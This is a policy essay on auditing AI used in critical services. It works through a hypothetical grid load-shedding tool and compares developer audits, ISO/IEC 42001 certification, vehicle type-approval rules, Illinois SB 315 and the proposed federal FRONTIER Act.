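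A system can also be unsafe even when each part works correctly. Suppose the grid is 300 megawatts short. The model correctly picks customers who together use 300 megawatts, and the vendor's filter correctly removes two hospitals that use 40. The engineer confirms that no hospital is on the list and approves it. The operator has then shed only 260 megawatts, and the remaining shortfall may bring down the whole grid, cutting power to the hospitals too. An assessor would find this problem by running the assembled system and adding up the megawatts, but could miss it by testing the model, the filter and the engineer separately.

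The fourth error concerns security. A company can protect its public product well but leave its training computers or stored weights exposed. The grid vendor's login and encryption might pass every test while an intruder at the developer tampers with the next model update, which then reaches the control room through the vendor's well-protected connection. A thief with a copy of the weights could also search, without time pressure, for inputs that mislead the tool. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), organisations that use other companies' AI, as the grid operator does, cannot reliably assess those suppliers' security, and there are no agreed procedures for auditing it.

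The examples only partly support Brundage and colleagues. An audit of the developer would help with the security problem, and with the wrong model if the auditor asked which versions outside companies use. It would not reveal the new meter numbers or the missing 40 megawatts, because both arise downstream of the developer.

### Objections to auditing organisations

Auditors who examine an organisation may end up rewarding it for its paperwork. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit agency. It had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers broke in through known weaknesses that it had failed to patch. An auditor who read only those documents could have been satisfied. Certificates for management systems, such as those under ISO/IEC 42001, raise the same concern.

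Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and warn that companies will work towards whatever auditors measure. The best protection is probably to follow a real decision from start to finish. For the grid vendor's last update, an auditor could ask who tested it, what they found, who approved it, and whether the version in the control room is the one they tested. The auditor can't answer the last question from documents alone, and has to inspect the software too.

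Cost is a simpler objection. Brundage and colleagues give very uncertain estimates for the lower two of their four AI Assurance Levels: $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit of one system, and perhaps $1 million or more for an audit that lasts months and also covers the company's wider practices. But many customers can rely on the same audit of a developer. If twenty utilities shared a $1 million bill, each would pay $50,000. A developer is also more likely to admit one audit team than twenty.

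For outside evaluators, access has been a harder problem than money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most of them have lacked access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards work. METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, piloted the first "embedded" assessment in March 2026, which the paper treats as proof that such work is feasible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes broad academic agreement that deeper access allows better scrutiny. It also describes a gap between the secure access arrangements that are possible and those that companies use.

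A verdict on a whole company can also make it unclear who is responsible for a particular failure. Suppose an auditor writes that the developer manages its risks well, and a month later the grid tool cuts off a hospital. Nobody can say whether the auditor was wrong. If the auditor had written that a named version with a named set of filters never listed a hospital for disconnection in 500 replays, an investigator could check that statement and look for what had since changed. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, partly because using teams from several firms can dilute accountability. That would settle who is responsible for the audit, but not whether the developer, vendor or operator is responsible for cutting off the hospital.

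Company audits are still useful, but these problems are a reason to keep specific technical findings alongside the general verdict. The most important objection for critical services is that a sound developer doesn't guarantee that a customer's use of its model is safe. Brundage and colleagues agree, and say that high-risk settings need their own assessments. They deliberately leave out companies that only deploy other people's models, so a grid operator has to look elsewhere for a method.

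### What the operator's own audit has to add

| Question | Audit of the developer | Audit of the grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its own safety rules before release? | Yes, from internal records and interviews | No |
| Could somebody steal the model or tamper with it? | Yes, for the developer's own computers | Only for the connections that the operator controls |
| What happens when a new version arrives? | How the developer tests and announces it | Whether the operator tries it out before relying on it |
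| Does the tool work with this grid's data? | No | Yes, from replays and logs |
| Will an engineer catch a wrong recommendation in time? | No | Partly, from drills |
| How many utilities depend on this model? | Partly, from records of the vendors that buy access | No |

Some evidence suggests that examining AI where it is used reveals things that model tests miss. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a fairness audit of a public employment agency, used operational records from the full recruitment process and measured how much an evaluation of the model alone would have missed. It also cites a 2025 review of 791 ways of evaluating AI, which found that they mostly concern models and outputs. An employment agency is very different from a control room, but in both, people and procedures come between the model's output and its effect on people.

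*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) offers a framework for outside assessors that covers both how an organisation designs and runs a system and the results the system produces. Kim tried it on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, found problems specific to each, and interviewed six experts. Two trials and six interviews provide little evidence, and neither tool had to act within seconds.

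For the grid operator, the audit should start with the live system. The auditor would compare its model version, instructions, filters and list of protected customers with those the vendor tested, then test it on recorded disturbances from this grid, including some with missing or faulty sensor readings. These checks would probably have caught the new meter numbers.

It should then examine the engineers who approve each recommendation. Their approval, which vendors and operators often cite, is a safeguard only if they sometimes refuse. The auditor can plant wrong recommendations in drills and count how many the engineers approve. Suppose the tool is wrong in 1% of disturbances and the engineers stop three out of four planted mistakes. If the planted mistakes resemble real ones, about 0.25% of disturbances will still end in a wrong disconnection. Engineers may well catch a smaller share when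 dozens of alarms are sounding, so the drills need to cover busy periods as well as quiet ones.

The auditor should also watch the operator run the grid without the tool, because a written fallback plan is of little use if the engineers who knew how to shed load by hand have retired. The auditor should find out who is allowed to switch the tool off and whether night-shift staff know they have that authority.

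Finally, the operator's audit has to extend to its suppliers. The operator should report incidents and near misses in the control room to the vendor, and the vendor should pass them on to the developer, because a flaw in a shared model may soon show up at another utility. The operator also needs warning of model changes. Its contract can require the vendor to announce each new version and keep the old one available during testing, but the vendor can only promise this if the developer has promised it to the vendor.

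## Certified management systems and their record on safety

A grid vendor that doesn't want twenty utilities sending their own auditors may offer them a certificate instead. The certificate would most likely be for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. Companies that develop, supply or use AI can adopt the standard, so the frontier developer, the vendor and the grid operator could each hold a certificate.

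### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

To meet the standard, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and act on what it finds. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The company chooses the controls it needs and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it included some and left out others.

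The certificate confirms that these arrangements exist and work within a stated scope. ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum accuracy for any AI system. The vendor could decide that one wrong disconnection in 100 disturbances is acceptable and still earn the certificate, provided it had reasons for that figure, measured its tool against it and responded when the tool did worse. An auditor can object to a careless risk assessment, but the standard gives the auditor no specific error rate to require instead.

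A vendor with several product lines could also limit the scope of its certification to the team that makes its billing chatbot and leave out the team that makes the grid tool.

### How the audit runs

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems. It sets a three-year cycle:

1. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, check the proposed scope and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit.
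2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe, and whether that works.
3. Somebody who took no part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate. A major nonconformity, meaning a failure serious enough to cast doubt on the whole system, blocks the certificate until the company has corrected it. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
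4. Surveillance visits follow at least once a year. They cover only part of the system each time.
5. Before the three years are over, a recertification audit looks at the whole system again.

Auditors work from samples at every stage. If a company has many similar sites, the accreditation bodies' rules allow a certifier to visit as few as the square root of the number of sites in the first audit, and 60% as many in each surveillance audit. For a company with 25 similar offices, the minimum is five offices in the first audit and three a year afterwards.

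The same applies to the company's AI systems. Suppose the vendor has 40 products and the auditors trace the records of five, picked at random each time, at the first audit and two surveillance visits. The chance that they never look at the grid tool is (35/40)³, or about 67%. Good auditors would pick products by risk, and load shedding should rank near the top. But the certificate doesn't show which products they picked, so a utility has to ask for the audit report.

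### Certifying a company and certifying a product

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, from environmental protection to data security, so a certifier could follow it without employing anyone who understands machine learning. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. They have to show that their audit teams are competent in AI and its risks, and allow enough time for the audit, given how many people work on the company's AI and how complex that AI is. This should make it harder to sell a quick audit by generalists, but the audit is still not a test of the software.

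Product certifiers follow a different rulebook, ISO/IEC 17065.

| | Management system (ISO/IEC 17021-1) | Product (ISO/IEC 17065) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence about the grid vendor | Interviews, records of changes, incident files | Test results, technical documentation, inspection of the tool |
| What the certificate means | The vendor runs a system that meets the standard | A named tool meets stated requirements |
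| What the certifier could miss | A faulty tool from a well-organised vendor | A later decline in a tool that passed |

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, write that a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess technical systems. The association of European accreditation bodies reasons similarly. It prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for the AI Act's own third-party procedure, because that procedure involves examining the technical documentation as well as auditing the quality system. It accepts management-system certifiers for some machinery, boats and radio equipment, but only if their auditors also prove that they know the product.

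A product test is not sufficient on its own. Under the EU's former medical device directives, assessors expected software makers to have their full quality system audited, even where the law allowed a lighter route. According to CEN-CENELEC, this is because nobody can test software exhaustively, so the assessor has to look at how the company develops it and monitors it afterwards. The newer regulations don't require a full audit either, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen the lighter route.

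Jacobs and colleagues think the argument is even stronger for AI that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque. Examining such a product once is inconclusive if the assessor doesn't know how the company will handle changes in the product's behaviour. They want both a product examination and a quality-system audit, although some EU procedures for products skip the audit.

### The European standard and the AI Act

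An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough to show the authorities that a European vendor complies with EU law. According to AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, a standard that is not harmonised under EU law gives no presumption of conformity. A provider can still use it as evidence, but has to explain how following the standard meets each legal requirement. AESIA recommends ISO/IEC 42001 on those terms.

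ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, the European standard for the AI Act, differ mainly in who sets the goal. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets its own objectives for AI, within limits that include its legal duties. EN 18286 starts from the law. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC define quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so a risky product would not count as good just because customers were happy with it. They note that this differs from ISO 9001, the general quality standard, which also covers customer expectations.

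Under the draft, the provider has to name the AI systems that its quality system covers, which would make it harder to leave out the grid tool unnoticed. The provider then writes a strategy for meeting the Act's essential requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each requirement, it has to choose a way to show compliance, such as a harmonised standard or its own technical solution. Other clauses deal with suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

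The last of these could matter a good deal to a grid vendor. The draft repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that engineers reverse by the evening may not qualify, however many people it affected. It would still qualify if somebody died or suffered serious harm to their health, or if property was seriously damaged. A vendor that wants to learn from near misses will have to collect far more than the law requires it to report.

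According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after a European Commission decision cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission cites a finished standard only after reviewing whether it accurately reflects the Act.

EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, the duty to have a quality management system, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes too far when it says the standard "changes everything". CEN-CENELEC also call it one of the first building blocks, alongside standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Following EN 18286 gives a vendor a recognised way to organise its work on accuracy, but does not show that its tool is accurate. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure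 check their own quality systems, so they do not need a certificate.

### Do certified companies have fewer accidents?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a safety record. Older standards share its basic design (policy, risk assessment, internal audit, correction), and researchers have studied what happened to the companies that adopted them.

The most useful study concerns injuries at work. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of the current occupational safety standard, ISO 45001. They used US government injury data for individual workplaces to compare certified workplaces with others over time. Workplaces that got certified were already safer than others, and certification reduced their injuries and illnesses by about a further 20%.

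The central difficulty in all research on certification and safety is separating the effect of the certificate from the fact that careful vendors may be more likely to obtain one. Suppose 100 careful vendors have two incidents a year each and 100 careless vendors have six. If 80 of the careful vendors and 20 of the careless ones obtain a certificate, the certified group averages 2.8 incidents and the uncertified group 5.2. Certified vendors have 46% fewer incidents, even though the certificate has not prevented any.

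This may not matter to a utility choosing a vendor, because the certificate still helps it find the careful ones, but it should matter a great deal to a legislator. If the law required all 200 vendors to get the certificate, the average would stay at four, and buyers could no longer use the certificate to tell vendors apart.

Studies of other standards find smaller or less certain benefits. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar non-adopters. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and their total injury costs did not fall, which is not very surprising because ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard. Matching also accounts only for what researchers can observe, such as size and industry.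 If better-managed companies are more likely to apply for certification, their management may explain some of the difference.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,700 US facilities and found that joining the environmental standard ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. The analysis corrected statistically for facilities choosing whether to join, but such corrections rest on assumptions about why facilities join, which the data can't fully confirm. The study measured legal compliance, which is related to environmental harm, rather than the harm itself.

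In an earlier systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management System Interventions*, Robson and colleagues (2007) judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems. The later injury study is stronger than much of the evidence they reviewed, but it is a single study of one standard in one country.

Information security is the field closest to AI oversight, but the evidence there is poorer. Companies don't reliably disclose breaches, and a certified company with good monitoring may discover more of them than a careless competitor does. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. This is a raw comparison between organisations that chose the scheme and others that did not, so it has the same problem as the evidence on the 200 vendors. Cyber Essentials also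 certifies five specific kinds of technical protection, such as firewalls and prompt security updates, rather than a management system, so its effect, if real, may support checking particular controls.

### What carries over to AI

Based on this research, it seems reasonable to treat ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as weak evidence that a company is more careful, but it would be a mistake to apply the 20% figure to those certificates.

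Workplace injuries are common, and safety managers have known for decades how to prevent many of them. An auditor who finds an unguarded saw can be confident that guarding it will reduce the risk of injury. There is much less agreement about which procedures prevent a language model from giving bad advice in a storm. The vendor's management system also has little effect on the model, which the developer controls.

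The accidents that matter most for critical services are also too rare for this kind of study. Suppose a certificate cut the yearly chance of a major AI-related blackout from 1% to 0.8% per operator, the same 20% reduction. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a study would need roughly 35,000 operator-years with the certificate and as many without. Nobody will have that much data for grid software. Researchers would instead have to count frequent events, such as wrong recommendations that engineers stopped, and assume that disasters become rarer when these do. That assumption may fail, because a company can become very good at catching everyday mistakes and remain exposed to a flaw that appears only in an exceptional storm.

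As a cheaper first step, certifiers could publish the scope of each certificate, and operators could share incident records in a common format. Researchers could then at least compare each vendor's incidents before and after certification. Without this information, they will have little evidence beyond testimonials, even after another decade of certification.

### Cars: an audit and a test in the same law

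Vehicle rules combine the two kinds of assessment. Under a 1958 UN agreement, participating countries apply common technical regulations and recognise one another's approvals. A manufacturer applies to a public approval authority for each type of vehicle, and can't sell that type in those countries without the approvals their law requires.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is the clearest example of checking both the company and its product. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, first audits how the manufacturer finds and manages cyber risks across the company. If the manufacturer passes, the authority issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The manufacturer needs this certificate to apply for approval of a vehicle type. The authority can still refuse that approval, because it also examines the risk assessment for the vehicle type and tests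 a vehicle to verify that the documented protections are in place.

UN Regulation 157 applies the same idea to automated driving. It has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads while the driver attends to something else. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must show that it has a safety management system covering development, production and use. Assessors examine the manufacturer's safety analysis, then test the car on a track and on public roads.

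Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the regulation also contains hard performance requirements. When a slower car cuts in ahead, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. If the automated car is 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of nearly 12 metres. A manufacturer with excellent procedures whose car hits the other vehicle at a gap of 15 metres has failed.

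The formula covers one manoeuvre, but real traffic produces many variations of it. The audit helps because it examines how the manufacturer looks for dangerous situations that are not on the test list and what it does with reports from cars already on the road. We don't yet know whether using both prevents more crashes than using either alone. The case for using both rests on engineering judgement rather than on a comparison of countries or manufacturers.

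The UN is preparing a broader regulation that would cover automated driving systems beyond lane keeping. It would combine an audit of the safety management system with a "safety case" (the manufacturer's structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. The UN's vehicle forum planned to vote on it in June 2026. Regulations under the 1958 agreement enter into force at least six months after notification, so even on that timetable no manufacturer could obtain an approval under the new one during 2026. Regulation 157 remains the UN rule in force for cars that drive themselves on motorways.

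The United States and China are outside the 1958 agreement, so the forum has prepared a parallel text for them under a separate 1998 agreement. Countries have to turn that text into national law before it binds anyone. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the conformity assessment in the EU's AI Act does not yet apply to AI in vehicles, and that the Act's requirements are to be introduced later through changes to vehicle law.

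An energy regulator could use the same basic arrangement, with an audit of the grid vendor's handling of updates every three years and a fixed set of simulated disturbances that each version of the tool must pass. Setting the pass mark would be harder. Regulation 157's guidance compares the automated car with a competent and careful human driver, and engineers can measure such a driver's reaction time and braking. Grid engineers have no agreed equivalent for deciding which customers to disconnect.

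## What the auditor checks against: a company's own plan, a standard or adequate safety

An auditor needs a criterion to decide whether the grid tool passes. It can be the vendor's own plan, in which case the auditor checks whether the vendor followed it. It can also be a technical standard that outsiders have agreed on. Or the auditor can judge directly whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the plan or the standard requires. US and European laws use all three criteria, and "safety audit" can mean a check against any of them.

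### One grid tool, three verdicts

Suppose the grid vendor promises in its plan to replay 500 past disturbances with each new version, release the version only if it recommends a wrong disconnection in at most 1% of them, and have the head of safety sign the release. The latest version recommended a wrong disconnection in four of the 500, or 0.8%, and the head of safety signed. An auditor who checks the vendor against its plan looks at the test records and the signature, and passes the vendor.

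Suppose an industry standard for such software requires the same test with a tenth of the sensor readings missing, because storms damage sensors. The vendor never ran that test, so it doesn't meet the standard. If the vendor ran the test and the software stayed within the standard's limit, it would pass, and the auditor would not have to decide whether the limit was sensible.

An auditor judging adequacy has to work out what an error rate of 0.8% means in practice. If twenty utilities use the tool and each has 25 serious disturbances a year, the tool will recommend about four wrong disconnections a year. If one of the four errors in the test would have cut off a hospital, the vendor should expect roughly one such recommendation a year. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the safeguards are inadequate, even though the vendor kept every promise. The vendor may have chosen its 1% target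 only because the previous version achieved it.

A more careful vendor, by contrast, might promise no wrong disconnections and two signatures on every release. If one signature is missing, the vendor has broken its plan, although its tool is the safer of the two. A utility that ranked vendors by how well they follow their own plans would choose the less safe tool.

Checking a company against its own plan also gives it a reason to promise little, especially where the law can fine it for breaking a promise. Publishing the plan helps somewhat, because customers and journalists can see if it is vague. An advantage of this approach is that two auditors with the same records should reach the same answer. If they had to judge whether safety was adequate, equally competent auditors could disagree about how many wrong disconnections people should have to put up with.

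### What Illinois requires

Illinois became the first US state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) refers to audits of AI models, and Morrison Foerster to safety audits of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describe an audit of the developer's compliance. A model audit would normally require testing the model, which a compliance audit might not.

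The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles the question. Under Section 10(d), the third party audits "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That means Section 10 rather than the whole Act, and Section 10 requires a large frontier developer to do the following:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company;
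- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

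So the firms that call it a compliance audit are right. The auditor may need to read test results to confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised, but doesn't have to run any tests. The audit doesn't cover the duties to report incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections of the law. An auditor would look at incidents only because the framework has to explain how the company responds to them.

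Most of this checks the company against its own plan. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic but sets no minimum for what the approach must achieve. If a developer sets its threshold for dangerous capabilities far too high and then keeps to it, the auditor has to report compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This could reveal that a safety team is being ignored, but it mainly shows how reliably the company follows its plan.

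The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the framework duty also begins in 2028, so the first auditors will have little compliance history under the Illinois law to examine. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

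The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such specialists could qualify. Illinois does not license auditors or approve a developer's choice of auditor, but the Act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but AI safety auditors have not yet developed their own. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as time to build that expertise.

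The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. The Act mentions materials but not interviews or access to live systems, so a developer might refuse those. An auditor who could only read documents would find it hard to tell whether staff follow the framework under pressure.

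The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- the assessment of internal controls;
- the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the information they reviewed.

The lead auditor signs it. The words "substantially" and "material" let the auditor leave out small breaches. This is sensible for one missing signature but less so for a dozen.

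The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

The two state bodies have no clear right to the full report. The developer has to keep it for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but the Act again allows redactions if officials ask to see it. Legislators exempted any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so they apparently expected that officials might get one, perhaps because the developer shared it voluntarily or through a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, the attorney general, who alone can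 sue under the Act, may see no more of the audit than the public does.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but neither requires them to hire an independent auditor. Latham & Watkins find "no analog in California or New York law" to the Illinois duty. Developers in those states must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but those assessments don't have to check whether the developer followed its framework.

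In practice, the state laws differ in who would notice if a company broke its own rules. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for bioweapons knowledge before every release, and the company skips the test to meet a deadline. In California or New York, the attorney general would probably learn of this only from a whistleblower, an incident or a careful reader of the company's reports. In Illinois, an auditor should discover the skipped test within about a year and would have to report it if it was material. None of the three states would require the auditor or the attorney general to decide whether the test was any good.

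None of these laws requires an audit of the grid vendor, unless it trains frontier models itself.

### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add an assessment of adequacy for the largest companies. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that larger proposal in June 2026, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft. The draft proposed to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

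The bill is not law. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026. By early September its record showed no further action. Other AI bills had cleared committee but gone no further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's plan for independent audits the same month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

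Trahan has since revised the bill. On 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan were still talking. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place and contains no binding federal safety standards. Unless Congress passes a version before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

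Hashim and colleagues compare it with two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against safety standards that the government sets. It would therefore rely mainly on the second yardstick, a standard. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before the Illinois duty begins. Auditors hired that quickly may well start with the companies' own frameworks, since those already exist.

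### Two checks in the July bill

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, combines the first and third yardsticks. A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own framework. The bill copies much of the Illinois wording on the auditor's competence and report, but gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, which would limit how little a framework could contain.

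The July text is inconsistent about who sees the full audit report. One provision has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted copy, but another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The second would make the first largely pointless, so a court or a later draft would have to resolve the conflict.

A very large developer would need the same yearly audit and also a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would continually assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that the company uses only internally. The process would run as follows:

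1. The IVO decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

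If the IVO learns something that invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it has seven days to report that too. This is a big improvement on a yearly audit, because a model can change several times in a year. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could also see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it on request.

| Law or bill | Yardstick | Required outside check | Government access to the full report |
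|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The developer's own framework | None | No audit report exists |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's own framework and the other duties in Section 10 | A yearly audit from 2028 | No clear right |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, large developers | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | A yearly audit | Probably, but the text is inconsistent |
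| FRONTIER Act, July text, very large developers | The same, plus "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | A yearly audit, plus IVO reports at least every six months | Yes |

The July text would have replaced the state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of the sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause on state laws. A company large enough for the Illinois audit but too small for the federal one would then have needed no audit.

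### Getting and losing an IVO licence

An organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it intends to use, its procedure for prescribing corrections, how it will keep up with the technology, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels.

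Nobody could satisfy the last condition if "ensure" were taken literally, because an assessor can find weaknesses and recommend corrections, but the developer decides whether to make them. The duty to hire an IVO starts only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, so under that reading no IVO would be licensed and the assessment of adequacy would never begin. The Under Secretary would more likely read the word as requiring a sound method, but the sponsors could have written that.

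Under the bill, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the AI industry;
- models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
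- it has failed to meet its other obligations as an IVO.

Under an exception to the fourth ground, an IVO keeps its licence if it identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the developer's failure to make them was the cause. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to recommend every conceivable precaution so that they can point to the right one afterwards. Developers could then find it hard to tell which few recommendations matter.

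The developer itself faces lighter penalties. The July text sets fines for companies that don't hire an IVO, refuse it access or fail to report, but none for falling short of acceptable levels. Later regulations would define when corrections become mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a much higher threshold than inadequate safeguards.

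### Can an assessor weigh benefits against catastrophe?

The July bill defines acceptable levels as enough mitigation to make the "anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $13 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause would kill 10,000 people. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, so that catastrophe would cost $130 billion. The benefits would then outweigh the risk as long as the catastrophe's yearly probability was below 10%. On this reading, a model with a 9% yearly chance of causing 10,000 deaths would pass, though very few people would accept that risk.

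For larger catastrophes, the answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the worst case is a billion deaths, the break-even probability falls to one in a million per year. An expert who estimates one in 100,000 would fail the model, while one who estimates one in ten million would pass it. Testing cannot settle their disagreement, so the IVO would have to choose which expert to believe. No realistic number of trials without a failure could rule out rates this low, and nobody can run a trial of an unprecedented catastrophe.

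The definition is also weak because it compares only total benefits with total risk. Suppose the first model has a 5% yearly chance of its catastrophe, an expected loss of $6.5 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that risk. The safeguard is clearly worth buying, but the definition does not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. British workplace safety law has a better rule. Employers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

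The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers receive most of the benefits, while a catastrophe could kill people who never used the model. Under this definition, a developer may also take more catastrophic risk if its model is more useful, even though the abilities that help a biologist can also help somebody building a weapon.

The bill's supporters could fairly reply that every safety rule involves a trade-off. Society accepts some deaths from cars and medicines because both are useful, and a regulator who sets a fixed limit has made the same comparison without writing it down. Regulations could also require IVOs to give extra weight to very large disasters. The test might work well enough at the extremes, where a developer has almost no safeguards or a model can do little harm.

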